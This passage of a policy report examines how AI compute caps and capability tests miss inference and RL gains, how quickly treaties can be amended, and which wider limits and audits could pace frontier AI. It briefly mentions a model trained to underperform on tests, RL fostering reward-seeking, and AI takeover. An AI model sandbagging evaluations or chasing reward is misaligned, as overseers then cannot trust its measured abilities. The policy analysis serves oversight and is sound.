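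Caparelli Piochi, in the poster *The Inference Gap*, is concerned with the EU's rules and pairs three gaps in them with three reforms:

| Gap | Reform |
|---|---|
| Threshold decoupling: with enough inference, a model below the training-compute threshold can match frontier models | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for each call |
| Evaluation staleness: testers use smaller budgets than users later have | Testers run dangerous-capability tests at the largest budget available to users |
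| Reasoning opacity: auditors cannot see hidden reasoning, and visible reasoning may not reflect what drove the answer | Developers log full reasoning for high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request |

The poster argues that regulators could add all three reforms to the EU's code of practice without waiting for a research breakthrough. This is plausible for the first two but less certain for logging, because the poster itself treats the faithfulness of written reasoning as an open research problem. The reforms also do not cover distillation.

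### How developers' frameworks treat budgets

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a budget in tokens, hours or dollars. Read literally, it covers anything the model could do on any budget, but evaluators can observe only what the model does within the budgets they try.

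OpenAI leaves itself some margin for error. It restricted work on Astra in August without proof that the model was at the Critical level, because preliminary tests could not rule it out. Constantin reports that AISI's later results supported the Critical rating. But the margin has no stated size, and if testers use too little inference, a model may appear so far below the Critical threshold that nobody thinks to apply the margin.

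One could calculate a margin from the curve:

margin in points = g × log₁₀(user's budget ÷ tested budget)

If g is 15 and users can afford 100 times the tested budget, the margin is 30 points, so the developer should act when the model scores 20% rather than 50%. But a state with $10 million could spend 100,000 times the budget of a $100 test. The margin would then be 75 points, and even a score of zero would not show that the model stays below 50% at the state's budget. The curve would probably flatten before that, and a state would spread its money over many targets, but no reasonable margin can make such a cheap test informative about a user with that much money.

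*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy as saying that the final assessment should include outside evaluations of Anthropic's models, or similar models, when available. A high-budget test by AISI could therefore affect the decision, but the wording does not require anyone to run one. For some abilities, Anthropic had not yet set a threshold and promised to keep assessing the risk.

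The appropriate budget depends on which attackers the developer is worried about, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often don't make clear whether they assume a novice or an expert. It also criticises the common practice of comparing a new model with earlier ones instead of with what people can do without AI. A small budget makes the comparison with earlier models even less reliable, because newer models tend to gain more from extra inference and a low-budget test therefore understates their improvement.

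Testing practice seems to be improving. Goemans and colleagues say that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, which means they at least have to choose a budget. They also note that the EU's code of practice requires some monitoring after release. However, AISI found in March that organisations did not consistently report the limits they had used. In a 2026 conference talk, OpenAI's Noam Brown still called on companies to update their frameworks to allow for realistic high-compute use (Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*).

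### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to test at several budgets and publish the curve of performance against budget. The budget should cover the whole task, so the poster is mistaken to focus on single calls. McFadyen and colleagues allowed only 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, yet some attempts could run to 30 million tokens. Whenever the record grew too long, their software summarised the earlier work and the model carried on from the summary. A regulator would learn almost nothing about such a run from a declared limit on each call.

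Large tests cost less than one might fear. Twelve Zero Energy runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, surely far less than AISI paid to build the network. Time may be a tighter limit than money. One GPT-6 Astra run took nearly two days, and according to the Stanford slides, the only sure way to know what an agent will do after a month is to run it for a month. Testers can save some effort by stopping early on tasks where the estimate is already precise, and AISI has released a tool for this. They can also reserve the largest budgets for a few tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in during such tests to clear incidental obstacles, such as a website's check that its visitors are human. Stepping in this way would be impractical across hundreds of tasks.

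Testers could instead run tests at small budgets and extrapolate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives some support for this, since performance on two simulated networks rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, with no plateau. But small errors in the slope can greatly change the estimate. In the example, a tester who knows only that g lies between 10 and 20 can place the crossing anywhere from 320 million to 10 billion tokens. Curves may also flatten beyond the tested range, as those of older models did on FrontierMath. And if a model scores zero at every budget the tester can afford, there is no slope to extrapolate from.

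A company that knows the curve could limit how much inference each user gets. Holding everyone to 100 million tokens per task would keep the invented model at 35%. But a user could save the model's summary of its progress and continue from another account, much as the testers' software does within one run. Goemans and colleagues suggest inspecting a customer's logs only when both an automated filter flags dangerous content and compute use jumps, but they are unsure whether misuse would need enough inference to stand out. The limit also wouldn't apply to open-weight models. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautions that open-weight developers may not match the latest jumps as quickly.

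Retesting after release deals with changes that nobody could have tested in advance. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new ways to get more from a model, then repeat their evaluations. Developers should also retest when prices fall, even if the model hasn't changed, because more people can then afford larger inference budgets. But a developer may learn of a dangerous technique only after attackers have begun to use it. It can still add safeguards to a hosted model or cut the inference budget, but for an open-weight model, a bad result mainly warns defenders to look for and fix the flaws that the model can now find.

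## How fast a treaty can be amended when training methods change

A developer that finds its tests out of date can change them within weeks, but states that had written a pretraining-only cap into a treaty would need one another's consent to change it. Developers have recently changed their training methods faster than states can amend most treaties.

### The pace of method change

Reasoning models spread among developers in about five months. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the next month.

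Reinforcement learning took ten months to grow from a small part of training costs in o1 to a cost apparently comparable with that of pretraining in xAI's Grok 4.

Pretraining then began to produce large gains again around March 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the methods behind this change, so nobody can date it from its first publication. Outsiders could not see its size until the companies released their loss curves late in the year. A treaty body that relied on public information would have learned about it eight or nine months late.

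The main source of progress shifted from pretraining toward RL and then partly back within about 18 months. In 2025, negotiators might reasonably have concluded that a limit on pretraining was obsolete and replaced it with a limit on RL. They would have regretted this a year later, so a treaty that responds to a new method should usually add a limit and keep the existing ones.

### Ways to amend a treaty

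In a full amendment, the parties adopt a new text and each government then ratifies it under its own law. *Conventions*, a guide from the UN's International Maritime Organization, explains that early shipping treaties usually required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, which was often more than the original treaty had needed. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974, governments put them all into a new convention.

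The new convention uses tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. An amendment to most of its technical annexes takes effect after two years unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A committee can shorten the period to one year. In practice, amendments generally take 18 to 24 months.

An adjustment is quicker than an amendment, but it can change only limits that already exist. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can speed up cuts to a chemical the treaty already controls, or revise the figure for how much damage it does. They must receive a proposal six months before they meet to decide on it. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the depositary circulates it, according to a note in the International Environmental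 Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar short procedure for its schedules, the lists of chemicals that inspectors watch most closely. By January 2019, the OPCW, which runs the convention, had evaluated two proposals to add chemicals, including the Novichok nerve agents. Russia objected at first but relented after proposing additions of its own, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus that November. No state had to ratify the changes, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives their effective date as 7 June 2020. National rules took longer, with the United States publishing its own in January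 2021 in the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021).

The Montreal Protocol allows a direct comparison between adjusting a treaty and amending it, because its parties adopted a set of adjustments and an amendment on the same day, 29 June 1990, in London. The adjustments took effect in just over eight months, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took 25 months, based on the dates in ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Later adjustments took about as long as the first, based on the dates in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). An amendment to the IMO's founding treaty took nine years, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime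 Conventions*.

| Change | Adopted | In force | Wait | How much a FLOP cap would loosen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 6 months | 1.8 times |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months | 2.1 times |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 months | 2.1 times |
| Shipping rules by tacit acceptance | – | – | 18–24 months | 5–9 times |
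| Montreal Protocol amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 months | 10 times |
| IMO founding treaty | 4 November 1993 | 7 November 2002 | 9 years | too long to estimate |

The last column uses Nesov's guess for 2026 that better algorithms are worth a threefold increase in compute each year. All the waiting times start at adoption, so they leave out the negotiations. For the chemical weapons schedules, counting from the OPCW's first evaluation in December 2018 raises the total from 6 months to 18 months.

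### What the European Commission can do

States can also delegate changes to a standing body. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. On paper, this is faster than every treaty procedure in the table.

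By April 2026, however, the Commission had not committed to using this power. A fast procedure removes one cause of delay, but officials still have to decide that a change is worth the effort.

The Commission was quicker to address which compute counts toward the threshold. Its guidelines included RL in July 2025, ten months after o1 was released. This took no new legislation, because the Act already referred to cumulative training compute. The word "pretraining" could not be reinterpreted to include RL in the same way. Most treaties also lack a body with the Commission's authority, so the parties would have to agree on any new interpretation among themselves.

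### Changing a number and changing what counts

Extending a cap from pretraining to RL changes the kind of activity the treaty limits, whereas lowering it from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP changes only a number. Epoch AI similarly argues that policymakers could keep up by revising the threshold from time to time if only pretraining algorithms improved. That probably won't be enough when new kinds of training drive progress, because nobody understands well how much capability each kind adds or how they interact.

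Treaties tend to allow quick procedures only for changing numbers. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments cover only chemicals that the treaty already controls, so its parties have needed full amendments to add new ones. According to a United Nations notification to governments, the parties again adopted both adjustments and a separate amendment at a 1997 meeting.

The closest parallel to a pretraining-only cap is the Montreal Protocol's restriction of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. This was legal, and no adjustment could stop it because HFCs were not on the treaty's lists. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs in 2009. The parties agreed in 2016, through the full amendment procedure set out in the Foreign,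 Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), and the controls took effect in 2019, ten years after the proposal.

Suppose a pretraining-only cap had been in force when OpenAI announced o1, and one party had immediately proposed covering RL. If the treaty had allowed this through an adjustment like those of the Montreal Protocol, the new limit could have taken effect around November 2025. By then, the leading companies' RL runs were already approaching the size of their pretraining runs. If the change had required a full amendment, and the parties had adopted it immediately and ratified it as fast as the Montreal Protocol's London Amendment, it would have taken effect in October 2026. At the pace of the protocol's HFC controls, it would not take effect until 2034.

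The delay would also make agreement harder. In its first years, the cap would push companies to spend their freed compute on RL and to pay for training environments and specialised staff. The companies' home states would then have more to lose from a limit on RL than when they signed. They might refuse it or demand something in return, such as a higher pretraining cap.

Such a dispute can stall amendments even under a treaty with tacit acceptance, as it did in shipping. In 2025, IMO members agreed on a "net-zero framework" that would charge ships for exceeding emissions limits, but they still had to formally adopt it before the tacit acceptance procedure could begin. The United States threatened supporters with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs. *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change* (Wittels, 2025) reported that it also proposed that the rules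 bind only states that explicitly accepted them. That October, members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025).

The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that International Maritime Organization (IMO) member states put off their decision on climate rules for shipping again on 4 December 2026 and will continue talks in 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the measures will now start in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027. The new text would also let shipping companies meet their targets by investing in green projects that pay them a return. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, two oil producers with a lot to lose from stricter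 fuel rules, proposed this option.

Several delegations opposed to the charge argue that compulsory payments fall outside the treaty's air pollution annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). If they are right, members could not use the annex's quick procedure for the charge. A state that wanted to protect its RL industry could similarly argue that RL does not belong in an annex about pretraining.

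### Writing a treaty that can adapt

Negotiators can avoid much of this trouble by defining the restricted activity broadly at the start and exempting what they want to leave free. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and define training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including RL. A technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars.

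A narrower treaty could use the same structure. For example, it could limit pretraining to 10^25 FLOP and exempt RL up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the RL run of the hypothetical model in earlier sections. The RL threshold would restrict almost no one at first. If RL later became more dangerous, the parties could lower the threshold through an adjustment, since only a number would change. States that wanted RL to stay unrestricted would see why the threshold was there and might resist it, but they would be bargaining before their companies had invested so much in RL. Extra inference would still fall outside the definition because it doesn't change a model's parameters.

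The Chemical Weapons Convention supports this approach. It already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so adding Novichok agents to a schedule extended inspection and reporting to these agents without creating a new prohibition. That probably made consensus easier to reach.

Scher and colleagues go further with a list of approved techniques. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on the list, so a new method would be forbidden until officials approved it. A slow procedure would then hold up developers rather than leave the public exposed to unreviewed methods. But companies would have to reveal their most valuable secrets to get approval, and the process would delay useful methods as well as dangerous ones.

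Pistillo and colleagues recommend that any compute threshold include a mechanism for updating it. The simplest mechanism for a FLOP cap is a schedule of automatic cuts. A cap that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years without another vote. The schedule could easily be wrong. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the cap would by then be 2.25 times stricter than intended, and if they improved fivefold, 2.8 times looser. Parties could correct errors of that size with an occasional adjustment. A loss cap would not need the schedule, but it would need the same broad definition to cover RL.

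Regular reviews are easier to agree on but achieve less. The draft treaty would hold a review conference every three years, which Scher and colleagues concede may be too long. If that cycle had begun in September 2024, the first review would have come well after both of the recent shifts in method. Reviews also don't change a treaty by themselves. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have met to review it every five years but have never amended it. It might work better to start a review when a measurement passes a set threshold, for example when a company's audited accounts show that RL uses more than a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

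An expiry date would force the parties to negotiate again. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an expiry date simple, easy to verify and well supported by precedent. But he warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse would spend the final months preparing to expand, and that companies could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. An expiry date also gives more bargaining power to the party that least minds the cap ending. A state with a strong RL industry could refuse to extend the cap to RL, knowing that if the other parties insisted, they would lose the limit on pretraining too.

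Provisional limits are the fastest option. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each would have a veto. Thirty days is long enough to halt a suspicious training run while officials investigate, but probably too short to settle a dispute over a whole method of training. If either government opposed the new limit, it could withhold approval until the limit lapsed.

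### Why states may refuse to delegate

A government knows less about what it is agreeing to when a treaty can be amended quickly. Finke argues that this matters more for AI than for most fields, because a government's view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. He expects states to be less willing to join if a council of experts could decide when limits should end, and more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control.

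A recent dispute over health rules suggests that the concern is realistic. In 2024, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus. The amendments created a new "pandemic emergency" category, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). They would have bound the United States by default, even though it was leaving the WHO. The US government formally rejected them in July 2025, and its health department (HHS) said that American policy should not depend on "unelected global actors".

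The department also claimed that the WHO would gain the power to order lockdowns. Experts called this "entirely untrue", according to the fact-checking article *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025). If a false claim could help justify this rejection, a government could easily justify rejecting a technical body that really could lower its computing limits overnight. Long waiting periods are also a risk, because they give a new administration time to reject what the previous one let through, as happened here.

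Other states could apply the health amendments without the United States, but an AI cap would probably collapse if either the United States or China opted out, so both will want some form of veto. Tacit acceptance could provide one indirectly. If negotiators copied the shipping rule but counted AI chips instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block any change on its own, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

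Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes and try to gain speed by having few decision-makers. Two governments can agree faster than the 100-plus that took part in the IMO's vote. But neither could make the other accept a limit on RL, so amendments would be quick only when both already wanted the change.

Governments sometimes give up more control when they are frightened enough. Finke points out that fear of nuclear war led states to accept unprecedented international inspections. A serious accident involving RL might similarly lead the parties to extend the cap to RL, but only after the harm had occurred.

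A fast amendment procedure also achieves less if states can withdraw before an amendment takes effect. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. Under that rule, a state that disliked a new limit on RL could leave before even a six-month adjustment took effect. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice and would make a departing state give up its large AI chip clusters. These terms would make quick amendments much harder to escape, but they would also give a cautious government a strong reason not to sign.

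## Wider limits and what they leave open

Even if the parties to a treaty could amend it quickly, they would need a better limit to replace the pretraining cap. By late 2026, researchers and AI companies had proposed four kinds of limit that go beyond pretraining: limits on all training compute, on the share of compute used for capability research, on the use of new models in AI research, and on the measured capability of finished models. Each would close some of the routes that a pretraining-only cap leaves open, but developers could still shift their effort to work that the new limit didn't restrict.

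| Limit on | What it covers | Where effort would go next | What auditors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Compute or loss in the first stage | RL, inference, relabelled training | Pretraining runs or base-model loss |
| All training compute | Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL for each model | Experiments, better algorithms, inference | Every large run, and the absence of hidden ones |
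| Share of compute for capability research | Training, experiments, data generation and internal agents | Serving customers | The use of every chip, and whether customers' results flow back |
| New models in AI research | A company's use of its latest models | Older models with more inference | Which model does which work |
| Measured capability | Test results of finished models | Abilities that the tests miss | That the tests bring out a model's full ability |

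### All training compute

A cap on total training compute would count fine-tuning and RL along with pretraining. The EU and California already count compute this way for their thresholds, so regulators would not need a new method.

Under this cap, a developer would have no legal reason to move chips from pretraining to RL and would choose whatever mix gave the best model. With a total cap of 10^25 FLOP, the developer of the hypothetical model from earlier sections could at most double its RL run. This would remove much of Kaplan's worry about companies applying very heavy RL to small base models.

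Developers would then try to make each permitted run more productive. Final training runs use only a small part of their R&D compute, and the cap would leave the rest free. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying training runs without slowing research builds up a "software overhang". A total cap and the narrow one both have this weakness.

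*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests how much more a cap on training would slow AI progress if it also covered experiments. In its model, the length of task that AI can complete depends on training compute and algorithms, and developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If growth in both kinds of compute halves, task length grows half as fast, doubling every twelve months, for example, instead of every six. A cap on training runs alone would slow progress less, because experiments could keep growing. The model also assumes that software improvements alone cannot produce runaway progress, which the paper calls contestable. If AI agents can speed up research without more chips, slower compute growth would delay progress less than the model predicts.

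### The share of compute spent on capability research

Larsen and Dean would limit experiments too. They propose capping the share of a company's compute used for capability research, which they define as any work that makes models more capable. Such research includes pretraining, RL, generating data, testing new algorithms, and running AI agents that help with these tasks.

Their example shows what a company's accounts might look like before and after such a change:

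| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customers' work that the company trains on | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points of compute that leave capability research, 32 go to serving customers. The company would earn money from the freed chips, which makes the limit easier to accept than one that leaves them idle. It would also have 2.7 times as much compute for serving, so it could offer longer reasoning to more people. This moves effort toward inference on existing models, which is probably safer than heavier RL.

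Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up more durable rules.

A calculation from a different starting point gives a similar figure. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that a company with a tenth of the R&D compute would go through this period about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. If the same relationship holds for a cut of that size, progress would be about three times slower, and a period that would have lasted six months would last about 19 months. The delay would be longer if the original period were longer.

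A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research also allows more of that research whenever the company buys chips. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Within about 16 months, a company growing at that pace would be using as much compute for capability research as it did before the cap.

### Keeping customers' work apart from research

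A company under this cap would want to use the compute it had set aside for customers to do research, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how it might. A friendly outside firm could buy access to the company's model, use it to generate training data or RL attempts, and send back the graded results. The company could also train on its ordinary customers' conversations. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. Larsen and Dean instead count customers' work as capability research if it feeds back into training.

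Either rule requires detailed records. Larsen and Dean would have companies log every job, including who ran it, which chips and model it used, and whether its output went into training. An outside auditor would check the results, and the company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. The logs would omit the text of requests from customers whose data the company does not keep, so auditors would need another way to classify that work.

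Each summary would describe a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capability projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of this compute went to disguised capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%, rising to 91% after four summaries. These figures hold only if auditors would recognise the disguised work.

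Larsen and Dean argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which would weaken the cap considerably but not defeat it.

What counts as capability research is also open to dispute. Westover and Sheffield consider the simplest solution, which is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some work, partly so that companies can spend compute on safety and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information. If the exemptions caused too many disputes, Westover and Sheffield would drop the ones for narrow safety research and product development.

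For safety research, AI Futures Project instead suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research with the 25% would pay for it and then share the findings with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

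### Delays on using new models in AI research

Another approach lets companies train as they like but makes them wait before using a new model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a speed limit among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

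Under Amodei's proposal, companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block internal training as well as commercial releases. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

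The initial wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects. The table shows these estimates beside Larsen and Dean's figure.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
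| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| | 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on capability research | about a year | The intelligence explosion |

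A wait delays full automation of AI research by roughly its own length and the later milestone by nearly twice that. The six-week pretraining delay has a far smaller effect because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates that effect. All these figures come from one group, which favors slowing down and is highly uncertain about its forecasts of the waits, so the ranking of the delays is more believable than their exact lengths.

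The estimates for the waits also generously assume that every small improvement starts a new wait, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by making many small updates, unless regulators added them together.

Companies could respond by giving older models more inference on each research task. Much of this work is coding, where extra inference often helps, so they might recover part of what they lost. They could also keep scaling up both pretraining and RL.

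AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the group's minimum shares for customers and safety, this would allow faster progress at first and slower progress once models became very capable, which is when the group most wants more time. It would also encourage companies to release models to the public before using them for research, giving outsiders a chance to react. The most extreme version would be a complete freeze, in which no AI could assist AI research.

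To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would have to know which model did each piece of work and whether that work was AI research. Lifland points out that they would also have to check that a company wasn't getting the same help from its own public service or a competitor's model. They would therefore need much the same records as they would to enforce a cap on research compute.

### Limits on measured capability

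A limit on what finished models can do would cover gains from pretraining, RL and inference. Amodei supports blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. Lifland thinks compute caps are more promising.

Kaplan wants measurements that would help companies prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after training. Those later measures can detect what RL added, but by then the model already exists and someone could steal it. He also calls for evaluators embedded in the companies, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

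Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. These figures would help regulators see the kind of progress that worries Kaplan, because a model's general test score might hardly change while its role in research grew quickly.

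Reliable testing remains the main obstacle. A test can understate a model's ability if it allows too little inference, as AISI's hacking results showed, and a company might also train a model to do badly on it. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect such training by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's training work. Both checks seem feasible with full access, but a treaty partner relying on published scores could do neither.

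Publishing enough evidence for outsiders to check whether a company had crossed a limit would also be difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a well-informed evaluator might be unsure whether a limit had been crossed, and the public would have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

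AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself, with several outside assessors estimating the chance that a company causes a catastrophe. In its example, each company is allowed an average existential risk of about 1% a month. Even this limit would be weak, because if three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. The group acknowledges that companies could pressure assessors and that a hostile government could abuse such subjective judgements.

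### What companies and governments have agreed

The main agreement between the US government and the leading companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

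- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of the company's board oversees the whole process.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits compute, loss or capability, so a company could greatly expand any stage of training without breaking the accord. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding but also said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

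An executive order that Trump signed earlier in 2026 set a 30-day window for the government to review powerful models before release. A draft in May had proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A review just before release comes after most of a model's pretraining and RL, so it might stop a dangerous release but would not slow the training.

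Amodei welcomes White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't restrict what either may build.

The companies' own commitments go somewhat further. Besides its 14-day wait and postponed pretraining run, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits, but their November essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, The Rupture Brief reports. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki was still urging rival companies to "establish a stopping point".

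### Whether to start with the narrow cap

A pretraining cap based on loss would be relatively quick to introduce. OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published their results. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because it also reflects gains in efficiency. Auditors could begin with a few large training runs and add RL or research compute once they had experience and access. A narrow agreement might also be easier to reach, since companies would not have to open all their records at once.

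These advantages are smaller for a cap measured in FLOP. A regulator that can count pretraining compute can usually count the final RL run too, and existing laws already require developers to do so. Leaving RL out would simplify the accounting only slightly, and it would encourage companies to expand the stage that carries more risk of reward-seeking. Other simple rules exist. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a temporary pause with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. Companies could still find ways to run their models more efficiently, but they would have no compute for frontier training.

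A narrow cap could also keep better rules from being adopted. Companies that accepted it could tell legislators they were already slowing down, while investing in RL that they would later want to protect. The 2–3 day estimate for Anthropic's postponed run suggests that this claim could be largely empty for a short pause. A lasting cap would probably slow progress more, because companies could not catch up with a later pretraining run. Ivanov's open-weight results suggest it could slow progress by as much as half.

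Governments could reduce the danger of crowding out by requiring audited compute accounts from the day a narrow cap took effect. Companies would then have to reveal how much compute they were moving into RL, and regulators would already have the records needed for most of the wider limits.
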